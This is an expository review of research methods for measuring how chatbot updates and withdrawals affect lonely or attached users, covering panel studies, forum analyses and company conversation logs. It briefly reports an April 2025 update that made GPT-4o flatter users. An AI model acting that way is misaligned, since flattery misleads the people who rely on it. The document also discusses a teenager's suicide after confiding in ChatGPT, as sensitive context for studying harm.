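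It is also unclear what the 108 people who stopped had given up. The paper describes them in one place as having quit Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. The team set their engagement to zero, so anyone who had moved to ChatGPT and confided in it nightly would also have received a zero. Leaving out all 108 gave similar results, so this probably did not drive the findings, but researchers who follow users of one product need to ask those who leave whether they switched to another.

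### Early signs of problematic use

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with the participants in Chandra and colleagues' five-week study from the summer of 2024. They wanted to know whether people's reasons for using AI predicted trouble controlling their use a year later. Of the 149 original participants, 114 answered.

People with stronger motives for use in 2024, whether escape, companionship, entertainment or getting things done, reported more problematic use in 2025. Each additional standard deviation of overall motivation was associated with a problematic-use score about 0.37 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Of nine personal characteristics, including loneliness and impulsivity, only age predicted problematic use, with older people reporting more. Suh and colleagues consider the null results for the other eight inconclusive because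 a sample of 114 would miss small effects.

Suh and colleagues also tested what connected motives with problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. The 60% is probably too high, because they measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey and the two measures overlap. The problematic-use scale was designed partly to capture people who turn to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

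Problematic use was rare, with an average score of 1.62 and only seven people above the midpoint. Because the first surveys did not include the scale, the study cannot show that anyone's use became more problematic. But Suh and colleagues compared the people whom Chandra and colleagues had asked to talk to a chatbot every day with those who had carried on as usual, and found no significant differences a year later.

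The list of products had to change between surveys, from five platforms in 2024 to thirteen in 2025, and the frequency scale changed from daily to weekly. The researchers therefore could not say whether people used AI more than before. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate changes in the systems from changes in the people using them.

### How drop-out can look like recovery

In the Character.AI panel, unhappier people were more likely to return for follow-up. In Suh and colleagues' study, the people who returned were older and less impulsive. At the start, 47% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 74% of those who did not return. Researchers can't easily predict which way dropout will bias a result, and the bias can be large enough to reverse it.

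In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 600 score 40 on a loneliness scale and 400 score 70. Over a year, the less lonely group improves by 2 points and the lonelier group gets worse by 10. In the second survey, 360 of the less lonely group answer, but only 40 of the lonelier group do.

| Who the averages describe | At the start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | 52.0 | 54.8 | +2.8 |
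| Whoever answered each survey | 52.0 | 42.2 | −9.8 |
| The 400 who answered both | 43.0 | 42.2 | −0.8 |

Users have become lonelier, but the survey averages show them becoming much less lonely. Comparing only the people who answered twice removes most of the error, but still shows loneliness falling.

Researchers can correct for this by giving extra weight to the kinds of people who tend to leave. Each of the 40 lonelier respondents would count for ten people, each of the 360 less lonely respondents would count for 1.67, and the estimate would return to +2.8. This works because, in the example, the 40 are typical of the 400 they represent. If the 40 had instead answered because their loneliness had not changed, while the 360 lonelier people who dropped out had got worse by 11 points, the weighted estimate would be −1.2 and the true change would still be about +2.8. Researchers could not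 detect this mistake from the first survey, so they also have to prevent drop-out, for instance by paying people more to return or by collecting several ways to reach them.

### When the same question means something else

Even if everyone stays in the panel, their answers may not be comparable over time. One item in the Character.AI survey asked whether people were proud to tell others that they used character chatbots. The average fell from 4.03 to 2.84 out of 7 between the two surveys, by far the largest drop among the five agreement items in the intensity-of-use scale. Different mixes of people answered the two surveys, but this difference would probably have lowered the items more evenly. A likely explanation is that companion chatbots had acquired a worse reputation. If so, the item measured public opinion as well as the person's bond with the chatbot.

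Statisticians check for this by testing measurement invariance, which means that a question relates to the underlying feeling in the same way each time. For question $j$ at survey $t$, they write a person's answer as

$$x_{jt} = m_{jt} + s_{jt}A_t + \text{error}$$

$A_t$ is the person's actual attachment, $s_{jt}$ is how much the answer changes with attachment, and $m_{jt}$ is the answer's starting level. In the pride example, $m$ fell while attachment may have stayed the same. Researchers fit the model once with $m$ and $s$ free to differ between surveys and once with each held equal across surveys. If the second fit is clearly worse, at least one question has changed meaning. Comparing correlations between years requires only that $s$ stay the same, but comparing averages requires that $m$ stay the same too.

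The test detects questions whose answers change differently from the rest, so it cannot be used on a single question, such as Folk and Dunn's measure of emotional isolation, or detect a drift that affects every question equally. Researchers can partly address these limits by asking people to rate a short description of an invented user. If participants in 2028 rate the same character as less attached than participants in 2026 did, their standard for "attached" has changed.

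Such drift may be as large as the effects chatbot researchers look for. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a blog post about a long-running German household panel, reports that answers to personality questions shifted by nearly the same amount among young, middle-aged and older adults between 2005 and 2013. It attributes this to a change in how Germans answer the questions, although a real change in people of all ages would look similar. The typical shift was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, while giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by 0.10.

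A panel also becomes less representative as new people start using chatbots, even if nobody leaves it. A panel recruited in 2024 contains nobody who started using them in 2026. Surveying only a new sample each year would include these newcomers, but researchers could not tell whether the results changed because newcomers arrived or because existing users changed.

### What interviews catch

Marita Skjuve, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, began following Replika users before ChatGPT existed. Her doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), includes repeated interviews with 25 new users over 12 weeks. Relationships generally grew closer as people disclosed more, but they developed differently depending on the benefits, such as better self-understanding, and the drawbacks, such as an unstable product. An average attachment score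 would not show these differences.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), 28 users answered open questions every two weeks. Some felt that conversations about daily activities, or play and fantasy, were personal or intimate. A researcher who counted only talk of secrets or feelings would have missed this. The range of topics also sometimes narrowed as a relationship matured, which a researcher might have mistaken for a loss of closeness.

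Replika has changed a lot since then, so these findings are best read as history. It was already changing at the time. Shortly after one round of Skjuve's interviews, SINTEF noted that new users could now choose at the start whether the chatbot would be a friend or a romantic partner, or leave the relationship open.

Interviews can also show how users experience an update. Lopez Torres (2023), in *Before and After Lockdown*, interviewed 20 Replika users starting in March 2022 and again starting in May 2023. In between, the company removed erotic role-play and added a more capable language model, which several users found cold. One said she felt she "had to start over essentially". Users called the days when a companion did not seem itself "Post Update Blues". Of the 16 who continued the relationship, half used Replika less but considered it just as important. A survey that measured only how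 often people used Replika would have suggested that those eight relationships were fading.

Twenty volunteers from Reddit groups about AI companions cannot show how common any of this is. People may also blame an update for a memory lapse or an odd reply. But their accounts suggest that any panel study could easily add questions to each survey about whether, when, and how the chatbot has changed. Researchers could then check the answers against dated tests of the chatbot.

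### A cohort built for a changing chatbot

A registered cohort would combine these remedies. Before any data arrive, its researchers publish how they will choose participants, what they will ask, how they will analyse the answers and what they will do when a chatbot changes. Suh and colleagues registered their design and questions in advance, but they had to work with a small sample that another study had recruited. For people in close relationships with chatbots, a good cohort would need the following:

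- A random sample of the whole population, including people who don't use chatbots. Non-users show how loneliness is changing for everyone else. Close relationships may be rare, though. If one adult in 50 had one, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100. The researchers could screen a larger sample, invite everyone in such a relationship and a known fraction of the others, and weight the results accordingly.
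- Fresh recruits every year. Comparing the people who start using chatbots in 2027 with those who started in 2026, at the same stage of use, shows whether the users are changing. The recruits also show how far drop-out has distorted the original sample.
- At least four surveys of each person, with loneliness, chatbot use and in-person contact in every one. Three are the minimum for the random-intercept model, but *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, a study of Chinese students, notes that it can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four.
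- Core questions that never change. If a question becomes outdated, the researchers add a new one and ask both for at least one survey, so that they can translate old answers into new ones. This would have rescued the Character.AI team's question about company.
- A version log. Participants such as Nora can record the product, subscription, model name and memory setting each time, and the researchers can test the same apps every month from new accounts. Donated chat logs could fill some gaps. The exact snapshot would still have to come from the company.

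The rules for updates are the least familiar part. They should define what counts as an update, such as a new default model in the company's release notes or a change that the monthly tests detect twice in a row. They should also specify which updates will lead to an extra survey and whether the main analysis will estimate separate effects before and after an update. Without such rules, researchers can choose where to divide the data after seeing the results, and could test one update after another until a chance difference looked like an effect.

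Adding a page of chatbot questions to an existing household panel, such as the German one, would be faster and much cheaper than founding a new cohort. These panels already follow random samples over many years, recruit new households and have answers from before ChatGPT existed. However, annual interviews would miss most of what happens between chatbot updates.

Researchers could also interview each person in such a cohort on a randomly chosen date. When an update arrived, some participants would have just answered and others would be about to. The two groups should be alike apart from the update and the few days between their interviews.

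## Updates and withdrawals as natural experiments

Although an update in the middle of a survey panel is usually a nuisance, researchers can study its effect if they know when the company changed the chatbot and have measurements from before and after that date. So far, nearly all of those measurements have come from Reddit and X, where people were already posting about their chatbots before anyone planned a study.

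### Estimating the effect of a dated change

The simplest approach is to compare the average before the change with the average after it, but this is misleading if the outcome was already rising or falling. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and their makers from October 2022 to December 2025. Over that period, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by about 0.12 percentage points a week. The midpoints of the eight weeks before a release and the eight weeks after it are eight weeks apart, so this trend alone adds about 0.9 points to the difference between the two averages. The share of negative posts fell by an average of 0.5 points around OpenAI's releases, so the trend could easily be larger than the effect of a release.

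An interrupted time series deals with drift by using the earlier data to predict what would have happened without the change. In its basic form, the outcome on day $t$ is

$$y_t = a + bt + \theta D_t + \psi D_t t + \text{error}$$

Day 0 is the day of the update, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the existing trend. $\theta$ is the immediate jump, and $\psi$ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. If distress was steady, jumped by 20 points and then fell by 1 point a day, $\theta$ would be 20, $\psi$ would be −1, and distress would have returned to its earlier level after 20 days.

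The forecast can still fail if something else happens at the same time, such as a frightening news story about AI. Difference-in-differences guards against this with a comparison group that the update did not reach. In an invented example, the share of posts expressing distress rises from 10% to 30% on the forum of an app that changed, and from 12% to 15% on the forums of similar apps that did not. The estimate is

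$$(30 - 10) - (15 - 12) = 17 \text{ points}$$

The two groups need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that without the update, distress would also have risen by 3 points on the first forum. Nobody can observe that, though the assumption is more believable if distress on the two forums had risen and fallen together for months beforehand. The comparison forums must also be unaffected by the update. If upset users leave for another app and post on its forum, distress will rise there too, and 17 points will be an underestimate.

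Advance notice can distort the baseline. Suppose the company announces the change two weeks early and distress climbs from 10% to 18% before the change happens. Researchers who use those two weeks as their baseline will get (30 − 18) − 3 = 9 points instead of 17. They can avoid this by using the period before the announcement, but then they're estimating the effect of the news and the change together. Similarly, if a company changes the model, the safety filters and the price in the same week, the estimate covers the combined effect of all three.

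The most serious threat to studies that use forum data is a shift in who writes the posts. Suppose that in a normal week, 10 distressed users and 90 contented ones each write one post. After an update, the distressed users write four posts each and the contented users still write one. The share of distressed posts rises from 10% to 40 in 130, or 31%, although nobody feels any worse. A comparison forum does not correct for this, because its users had no reason to start posting more.

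### Replika in February 2023

Until February 2023, Replika's paying users could engage in erotic role-play with their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without telling users. Companions that had joined in before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

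*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Software classified each post by sentiment and emotion.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
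| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Because the number of posts quadrupled, the shares are more informative than the counts. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022 it fell by 1 point, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. De Freitas and colleagues also compared the removal with a June 2023 update that introduced a feature called "Ask Replika". The negative share fell by 4 points around that update, which gives an estimate of 15 points.

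Neither comparison involves similar people whose chatbot stayed the same in February 2023. The 2022 figures allow for seasonal changes but not for the regulator's order, the publicity around it or further changes the company may have made to its filters. Only subscribers had erotic role-play, so free users would have been the obvious comparison group, but they were apparently affected too, since people reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

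De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this design cannot establish causation. Even so, the episode almost certainly caused the outcry. It is hard to think of anything else that would have quadrupled posting on these forums, and when two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika and 40 to the total loss of the companion. It is far less clear how much the episode harmed users' mental health, because even after the change, fewer than one post in 150 mentioned a mental health problem.

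*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the research, describes the effect as lasting close to a month. The negative share stayed above its earlier level almost every day, but the data stop at the end of February, 26 days after the removal. The effect may have ended soon afterwards or lasted until the company restored the feature.

To test causation, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and randomly assigned what it did. When the company didn't offer to bring the old companion back, people rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 on average if the companion turned cold, and 8 if nothing changed. With the offer, the average for a cold companion fell to 39. This shows that people expect the change to hurt and the option to go back to help, but people often misjudge how they will feel.

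### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI made several changes to what its users received.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Difficulty for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o | New people kept joining ChatGPT, so later users differ from earlier ones |
| April 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and withdrew it within days | Too short to show lasting effects |
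| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users | Users lost a model and the freedom to choose it at the same time |
| Within days | Restored GPT-4o for paying users | People could pay to get it back |
| September 2025 | Began to move some emotional conversations to other models, whichever one the user had picked | The change mainly reached people who confided in the chatbot |
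| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | About two weeks' notice, so distress could start early |

The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 is the most useful of these events, because it was abrupt and came with little warning. But it was also brief, so any measurement from later that month mixes the effects of losing the model with those of getting it back.

The restoration could have provided a comparison group, since paying users regained GPT-4o and free users did not. If researchers had surveyed both groups before and after, they could have used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of getting the model back. They would have needed to group people by the subscription they had on 6 August, before the removal. Otherwise, free users who were attached enough to start paying would have moved into the paying group, making the free group look less upset than it was.

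### What people posted about GPT-4o and GPT-5

The launch of GPT-4o may have mattered as much as its removal. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about becoming attached to it began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out. Their monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any such effect.

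Dai and colleagues describe their method as a simplified interrupted time series. They fit a line to each topic's share of posts, let it bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases, and keep a bend if it appears in at least half of 100 resampled versions of the data. The method can show that the trend changed around May 2024, but it tends to link the change to a model release because it allows no other dates. If attachment had started to grow in June 2024 because of a film or a viral video, the line would probably still have bent at GPT-4o's launch. The study also had no comparison forum. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they point out that people post about what seems worth posting. A rise may therefore mean that more people were attached to ChatGPT or that more were willing to say so.

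Shang and Liu (2025) report in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* that the average sentiment of comments on four AI forums fell after the release of GPT-5, from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.03). The drop is small, and comments remained positive on average. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a drop of 0.004 to one of 0.084. The result is also fragile, because only 937 of the 22,411 comments came from before the release, and the study doesn't account for a trend or use a comparison group. AI models did most of the research. In a separate test, the study found that GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and no warmth. Shang and Liu treat this as support for users' complaints, but it looks much more like a fault in the test.

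Rahimzadeh and colleagues have far more data and also find a backlash against GPT-5, followed by a recovery when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Sentiment towards a model is still a poor measure of wellbeing, because a negative post can come from a programmer annoyed by slow answers or a widow who has lost a confidant.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined what the complaints were about. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work or other practical tasks. These are shares of posts in a protest campaign, written by only 381 accounts. The share expressing attachment rises to about two thirds if we exclude the nearly 59% of posts that fitted none of the study's ten codes.

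Lai argues that the loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest. This fits with Keeman and Keeman's test, which found no clear difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two newer models, although the test had weaknesses. But Lai's evidence is that certain kinds of language tended to appear in the same posts, which cannot show that one grievance led to the other.

The campaign lasted well beyond August. Wu found 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. These posts show persistent opposition, but not whether individual users were still grieving, since a campaign can continue with new members or out of principle.

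Losing a companion app's familiar character seems to have upset people more than losing a general-purpose model. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two events. Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often described losing the companion completely. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Some of the difference may come from the forums, since people join a Replika forum because they have a companion, while a ChatGPT forum also attracts people who use it for homework or code.

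### Nineteen disruptions together

Any single event has its own peculiarities, so Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) combined many in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company altered or ended people's AI companions, and analysed the 19 that had a clear date and active Reddit forums. Their data cover about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Their interrupted time series analysis adjusted for daily changes on three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They used software trained on Reddit's mental health forums to identify posts that expressed distress.

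| Expression in posts | Change in odds when the disruption began | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | 0% to +21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −1% to +25% |
| Stress | +6% | 0% to +12% |

These are changes in odds, so if 2% of posts had expressed anxiety, the share would have risen to about 2.2%. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average change.

Disruptions did more harm when they removed something that the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% greater in these disruptions than in others (95% interval 10% to 91%). When the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while, the rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% greater (7% to 108%). Adequate notice made no clear difference to users' immediate reaction. These comparisons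 are tentative because there were only 19 events, and a company that handled one aspect of a change badly may have handled others badly too.

The averages are probably too high as a guide to ordinary updates. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction. Selecting events because users complained makes distress more likely to appear to rise. They acknowledge that their list may overrepresent controversial changes.

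The distress measure is another weakness. The software was trained to recognise suicidal expression on posts from a forum for people in crisis. A user who writes that a companion has died and that life feels empty may use much the same words without being suicidal. Such misclassification would increase when a companion disappears, which is when the study tests for an effect. A clinician could check this by reading a random sample of flagged posts from before and after each event.

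Some of the dates are also uncertain because companies released changes gradually or never announced them. If only a tenth of users have the new version on the first day, an analysis that expects a sudden jump will underestimate the effect of the change. The selection of events biases estimates in the opposite direction, and we can't tell from the results which bias is larger.

### What forum posts cannot show

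None of these studies can show how common distress was among users. Lai's sample comes from 381 accounts, while Dai and colleagues put ChatGPT's user base at close to a billion. Even among devoted users, forum data only shows how much people discuss a topic. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found that coping with updates and loss made up about 17% of the discussion. The share of people with AI partners who are struggling with an update could be higher or lower, since one person may post about it every day and another may never mention it.

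Forum studies also cannot show how long the distress lasted. Lai's data cover nine days, and those of Do and colleagues cover two weeks after each change. Longer records would not fully solve the problem, because someone who stops posting may have recovered, moved to another chatbot, or become too unhappy to write.

The posts also cannot show whether silent users were better or worse off. Some may have grieved privately, while others may have liked the new model or spent more time with friends. Lee and colleagues found that even among people in romantic relationships with chatbots, not all reactions to updates were negative. When most users don't post, a small change among them can offset a large change among those who do. If 1% of users post and their distress rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a fall of 0.1 points among the other 99% brings the average change to about zero. That average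 would hide the distress of the 1%, so a regulator would want to know both the average change and the change among those who post.

To study an update or withdrawal as a natural experiment, researchers need people who answered the same questions before and after the change, whether or not they posted about it. Hardly anyone has done this. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on altered or lost AI companions, found only 14 qualifying empirical studies among 1,450 records. Half were purely qualitative, and the review states its conclusions as associations. The survey of Replika users began after the app removed erotic role-play. When the companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, the researcher Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Those answers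 captured users' reactions as they happened, but by then the users already knew that their companions were about to disappear.

The main exception is the study by Lopez Torres, who interviewed the same Replika users before and after the removal of erotic role-play. But the study had 20 volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot estimate the average effect.

### Releasing updates in random order

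A company could avoid most of these problems by releasing an update to users in random order, which would make those still waiting a proper control group. OpenAI already releases features in stages, but it tends to start with paying users or users in particular countries, who differ from everyone else.

1. Before announcing the update, the company invites a random sample of users to answer a few questions about loneliness, mood, time with other people and closeness to the chatbot.
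2. It randomly assigns half of those who answer to get the update at once and the other half to get it four weeks later.
3. It asks everyone the same questions again after two weeks and after four, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.
4. It compares the two groups as assigned, even if some people found a way to switch versions.

The difference between the groups at week four is the effect of receiving the update rather than keeping the old version. Both groups see the same news, live through the same holidays and have had the same time to become attached. Because the company contacts people directly, the result does not depend on who chooses to post.

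The extra cost would be small for a large company. It has to keep both versions running during any staged release anyway, and assigning accounts at random takes very little programming. About 1,600 people in each group would need to complete the last survey to give the company an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the effect that Zhao and colleagues found on loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. People in close relationships with the chatbot are harder to study. If they made up 2% of respondents, the company would need about 78,000 respondents in each group to reach the same precision for them, so it would make more sense to find them first with a short screening question.

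Upset users may ignore the later surveys, so the company should offer payment and report how many people dropped out of each group. Users waiting for the update may hear about it from others and start to worry, in which case the difference between the groups would understate the update's effect. The comparison also ends when the second group gets the update. To measure longer-term effects, the company could keep a small random group on the old version for six months.

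Random delays would be wrong for an urgent safety fix, such as one that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. They are much easier to justify for a change of personality or the retirement of an old model, where the company doesn't know whether users will be better or worse off and a staged release would make half of them wait anyway. Researchers can choose which users to switch to a new version of a chatbot they run themselves, but only the company can do this for people who already have a relationship with ChatGPT or Replika. When a company retires a model, it could also randomly choose who gets an extra month with it or a tool to carry their memories over to the new one, and test whether this help reduces loneliness.

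## Conversation records from companies and users

A company that updates its chatbot has records of what continuing users wrote before and after the change, including users who never post on forums or answer surveys. These records also contain the text and time of each message, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memory, as the deactivation experiment did when it asked participants to estimate how long they used ChatGPT each day.

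A log may also identify the model. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, the history users can get from OpenAI includes the time of each message and the model used. Nora's download would probably show when her conversations switched to GPT-5.5 Instant in May, but probably not January's new personality instructions, which did not change the model's name.

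Logs record only what happens in the chat. If Nora writes less in July, she may have made a friend, fallen ill or moved to Claude, and ChatGPT's log would look the same. People who leave also drop out of the data, which can distort averages, as it does in panel surveys. Researchers can try to infer loneliness scores from what people write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation, these scores are only weak approximations that apply to a particular context.

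### Emotional use among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which accompanied the MIT trial, OpenAI built 25 classifiers to categorize conversations without any person reading them. Each classifier uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If any of these gives a positive result, the software runs the related ones among 20 narrower classifiers, which check for details such as whether the user seeks support or the chatbot uses a pet name.

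OpenAI has published different figures for the size of this analysis. An early version of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* on OpenAI's website gives over 4 million conversations in the abstract and over 3 million in the introduction. The later version gives over 3 million in both places, so 4 million was probably a mistake. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which most likely refers to the roughly 36 million classifier outputs, about 12 per conversation. A separate, preliminary comparison of text and voice used another 398,707 conversations.

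The 3 million conversations all took place in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with ChatGPT. Anyone who was among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any day was counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. OpenAI compared these power users with randomly chosen users of the same mode.

About 6,000 power users held most of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users had few or no conversations flagged, often less than 1%. In the top tenth, flags were common, and a few people had more than half of their conversations flagged. Emotional use was therefore concentrated in a small part of an already unusual group. The method may exaggerate this concentration a little, because longer conversations have more chances to be flagged, and someone with only four conversations needs just two flagged to reach 50%.

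OpenAI also showed users a short survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. One question asked whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's "personality" changed significantly. Power users and other respondents both answered close to neutral on average, with power users slightly more likely to agree. These averages could easily hide a small number of people who would be very upset. The survey also missed many voice users, since it appeared only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

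Linking the replies to the logs was more informative. Among about 400 people with both replies and logs, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, although the people who answered a pop-up may not be typical users.

Phang and colleagues then followed the power users over time by fitting a line to each person's daily rate of emotional conversations. For most people the trend was flat or falling, but for a small group it rose. Some of the decline may be an artefact. People were counted as power users from a day of exceptionally heavy use, so if they talked more emotionally on such days, their rate would tend to fall afterwards anyway. OpenAI could not tell whether the increases were caused by the chatbot or by something in people's lives.

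### Messages, people and weeks

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday use with a representative sample of conversations. Harvard's summary puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million for the study as a whole. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. The United Nations University lists the idea that AI "is becoming our therapist and companion" among the myths the study refutes.

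That conclusion doesn't follow, because 1.9% is a share of messages, not of people. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. The number of messages about relationships or personal reflection in a week was therefore about

$$2.5\text{ billion} \times 7 \times 0.019 = 332.5\text{ million}$$

The study's headline figures do not include how many each person sent, so the number of senders can't be calculated from those figures alone. The table shows how many senders different averages would imply.

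| Such messages per person who sent any | People in one week | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332.5 million | 47.5% |
| 5 | 66.5 million | 9.5% |
| 25 | 13.3 million | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 0.5% |

The share of people equals the share of messages only in the third row, because the average user sends 25 messages a week in total. If most people who raise such topics do so briefly, far more than 1.9% of users raise them. If a small group talks about little else, the share of users is smaller but is still millions of people.

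Researchers can't work out a monthly total from a weekly figure alone either. Suppose 66.5 million people send such messages each week. If they are the same people every week, the total over four weeks is still 66.5 million, and many of them may have a continuing habit of confiding. If they are different people every week, the total is 266 million, and none of them returned to the subject within the four weeks. Researchers have to follow individual users to tell these cases apart.

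Even then, the topic is a poor guide to who has a relationship with a chatbot. Someone who asks how to apologise to her sister is counted, while someone who tells his AI partner about dinner may be classified under cooking. Long-term users in an earlier interview study found this sort of everyday talk intimate. The 1.9% could overestimate or underestimate the share of relationship-related messages, and the table gives orders of magnitude for a topic, not a count of human-AI relationships.

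### What Anthropic's studies count

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts conversations instead of messages. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those in which people mainly wanted something written, and searched the rest for coaching, counselling, interpersonal advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. It found 131,484 such conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

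Counting conversations treats someone who returns to one long conversation every night the same as someone who asks a single question. The sample covered only 13 days, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category. A few heavy users therefore did not account for the result, but the sample can't show whether anyone came to depend on Claude.

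Anthropic found that people's language had become slightly more positive by the end of supportive conversations. It acknowledges that this may be partly because people tend to begin with what is wrong and discuss it more neutrally later. A person could also leave every conversation slightly happier and still become lonelier over a year.

The University of Michigan reports that Anthropic analysed another million conversations in 2026 and found that around 6% asked for personal advice. This new category includes questions about health, careers and money, so the figure does not show a doubling from the earlier 2.9%. Relationships made up only 12% of the category, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

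Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated whether a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to the chatbot, or let it make a decision that should reflect their own values. In the last category, some people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest and seemed to send them unchanged. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users showed severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

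These are mostly ratings of potential harm, because researchers usually can't see what the person did next. In a few cases they could, such as when users came back and said they regretted sending a message Claude had written, using phrases like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm, so satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of wellbeing.

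Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused the rise, the mix of users who chose to give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues are therefore right not to attribute the rise to a model version. Releasing the new models to users in random order would have helped identify the cause.

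For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues rated each transcript separately, which hides anything that develops gradually over several conversations. The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, shows how much this can matter. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised his family's lawyers, court filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. A classifier that saw only an early conversation would have labelled it as homework.

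Companies can follow people without revealing their identities. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used anonymous identifiers to follow 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through 812,650 conversations. The logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded everyone who was active in the first three months of data and treated the rest as new. Some of the rest had presumably used Copilot before and returned after a long break. The researchers also sampled similar numbers of people at each level of activity, from one active day to 50 or more. This is a sensible way to find enough heavy users, as long as researchers reweight the sample before describing users as a whole.

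### Who donates their conversations

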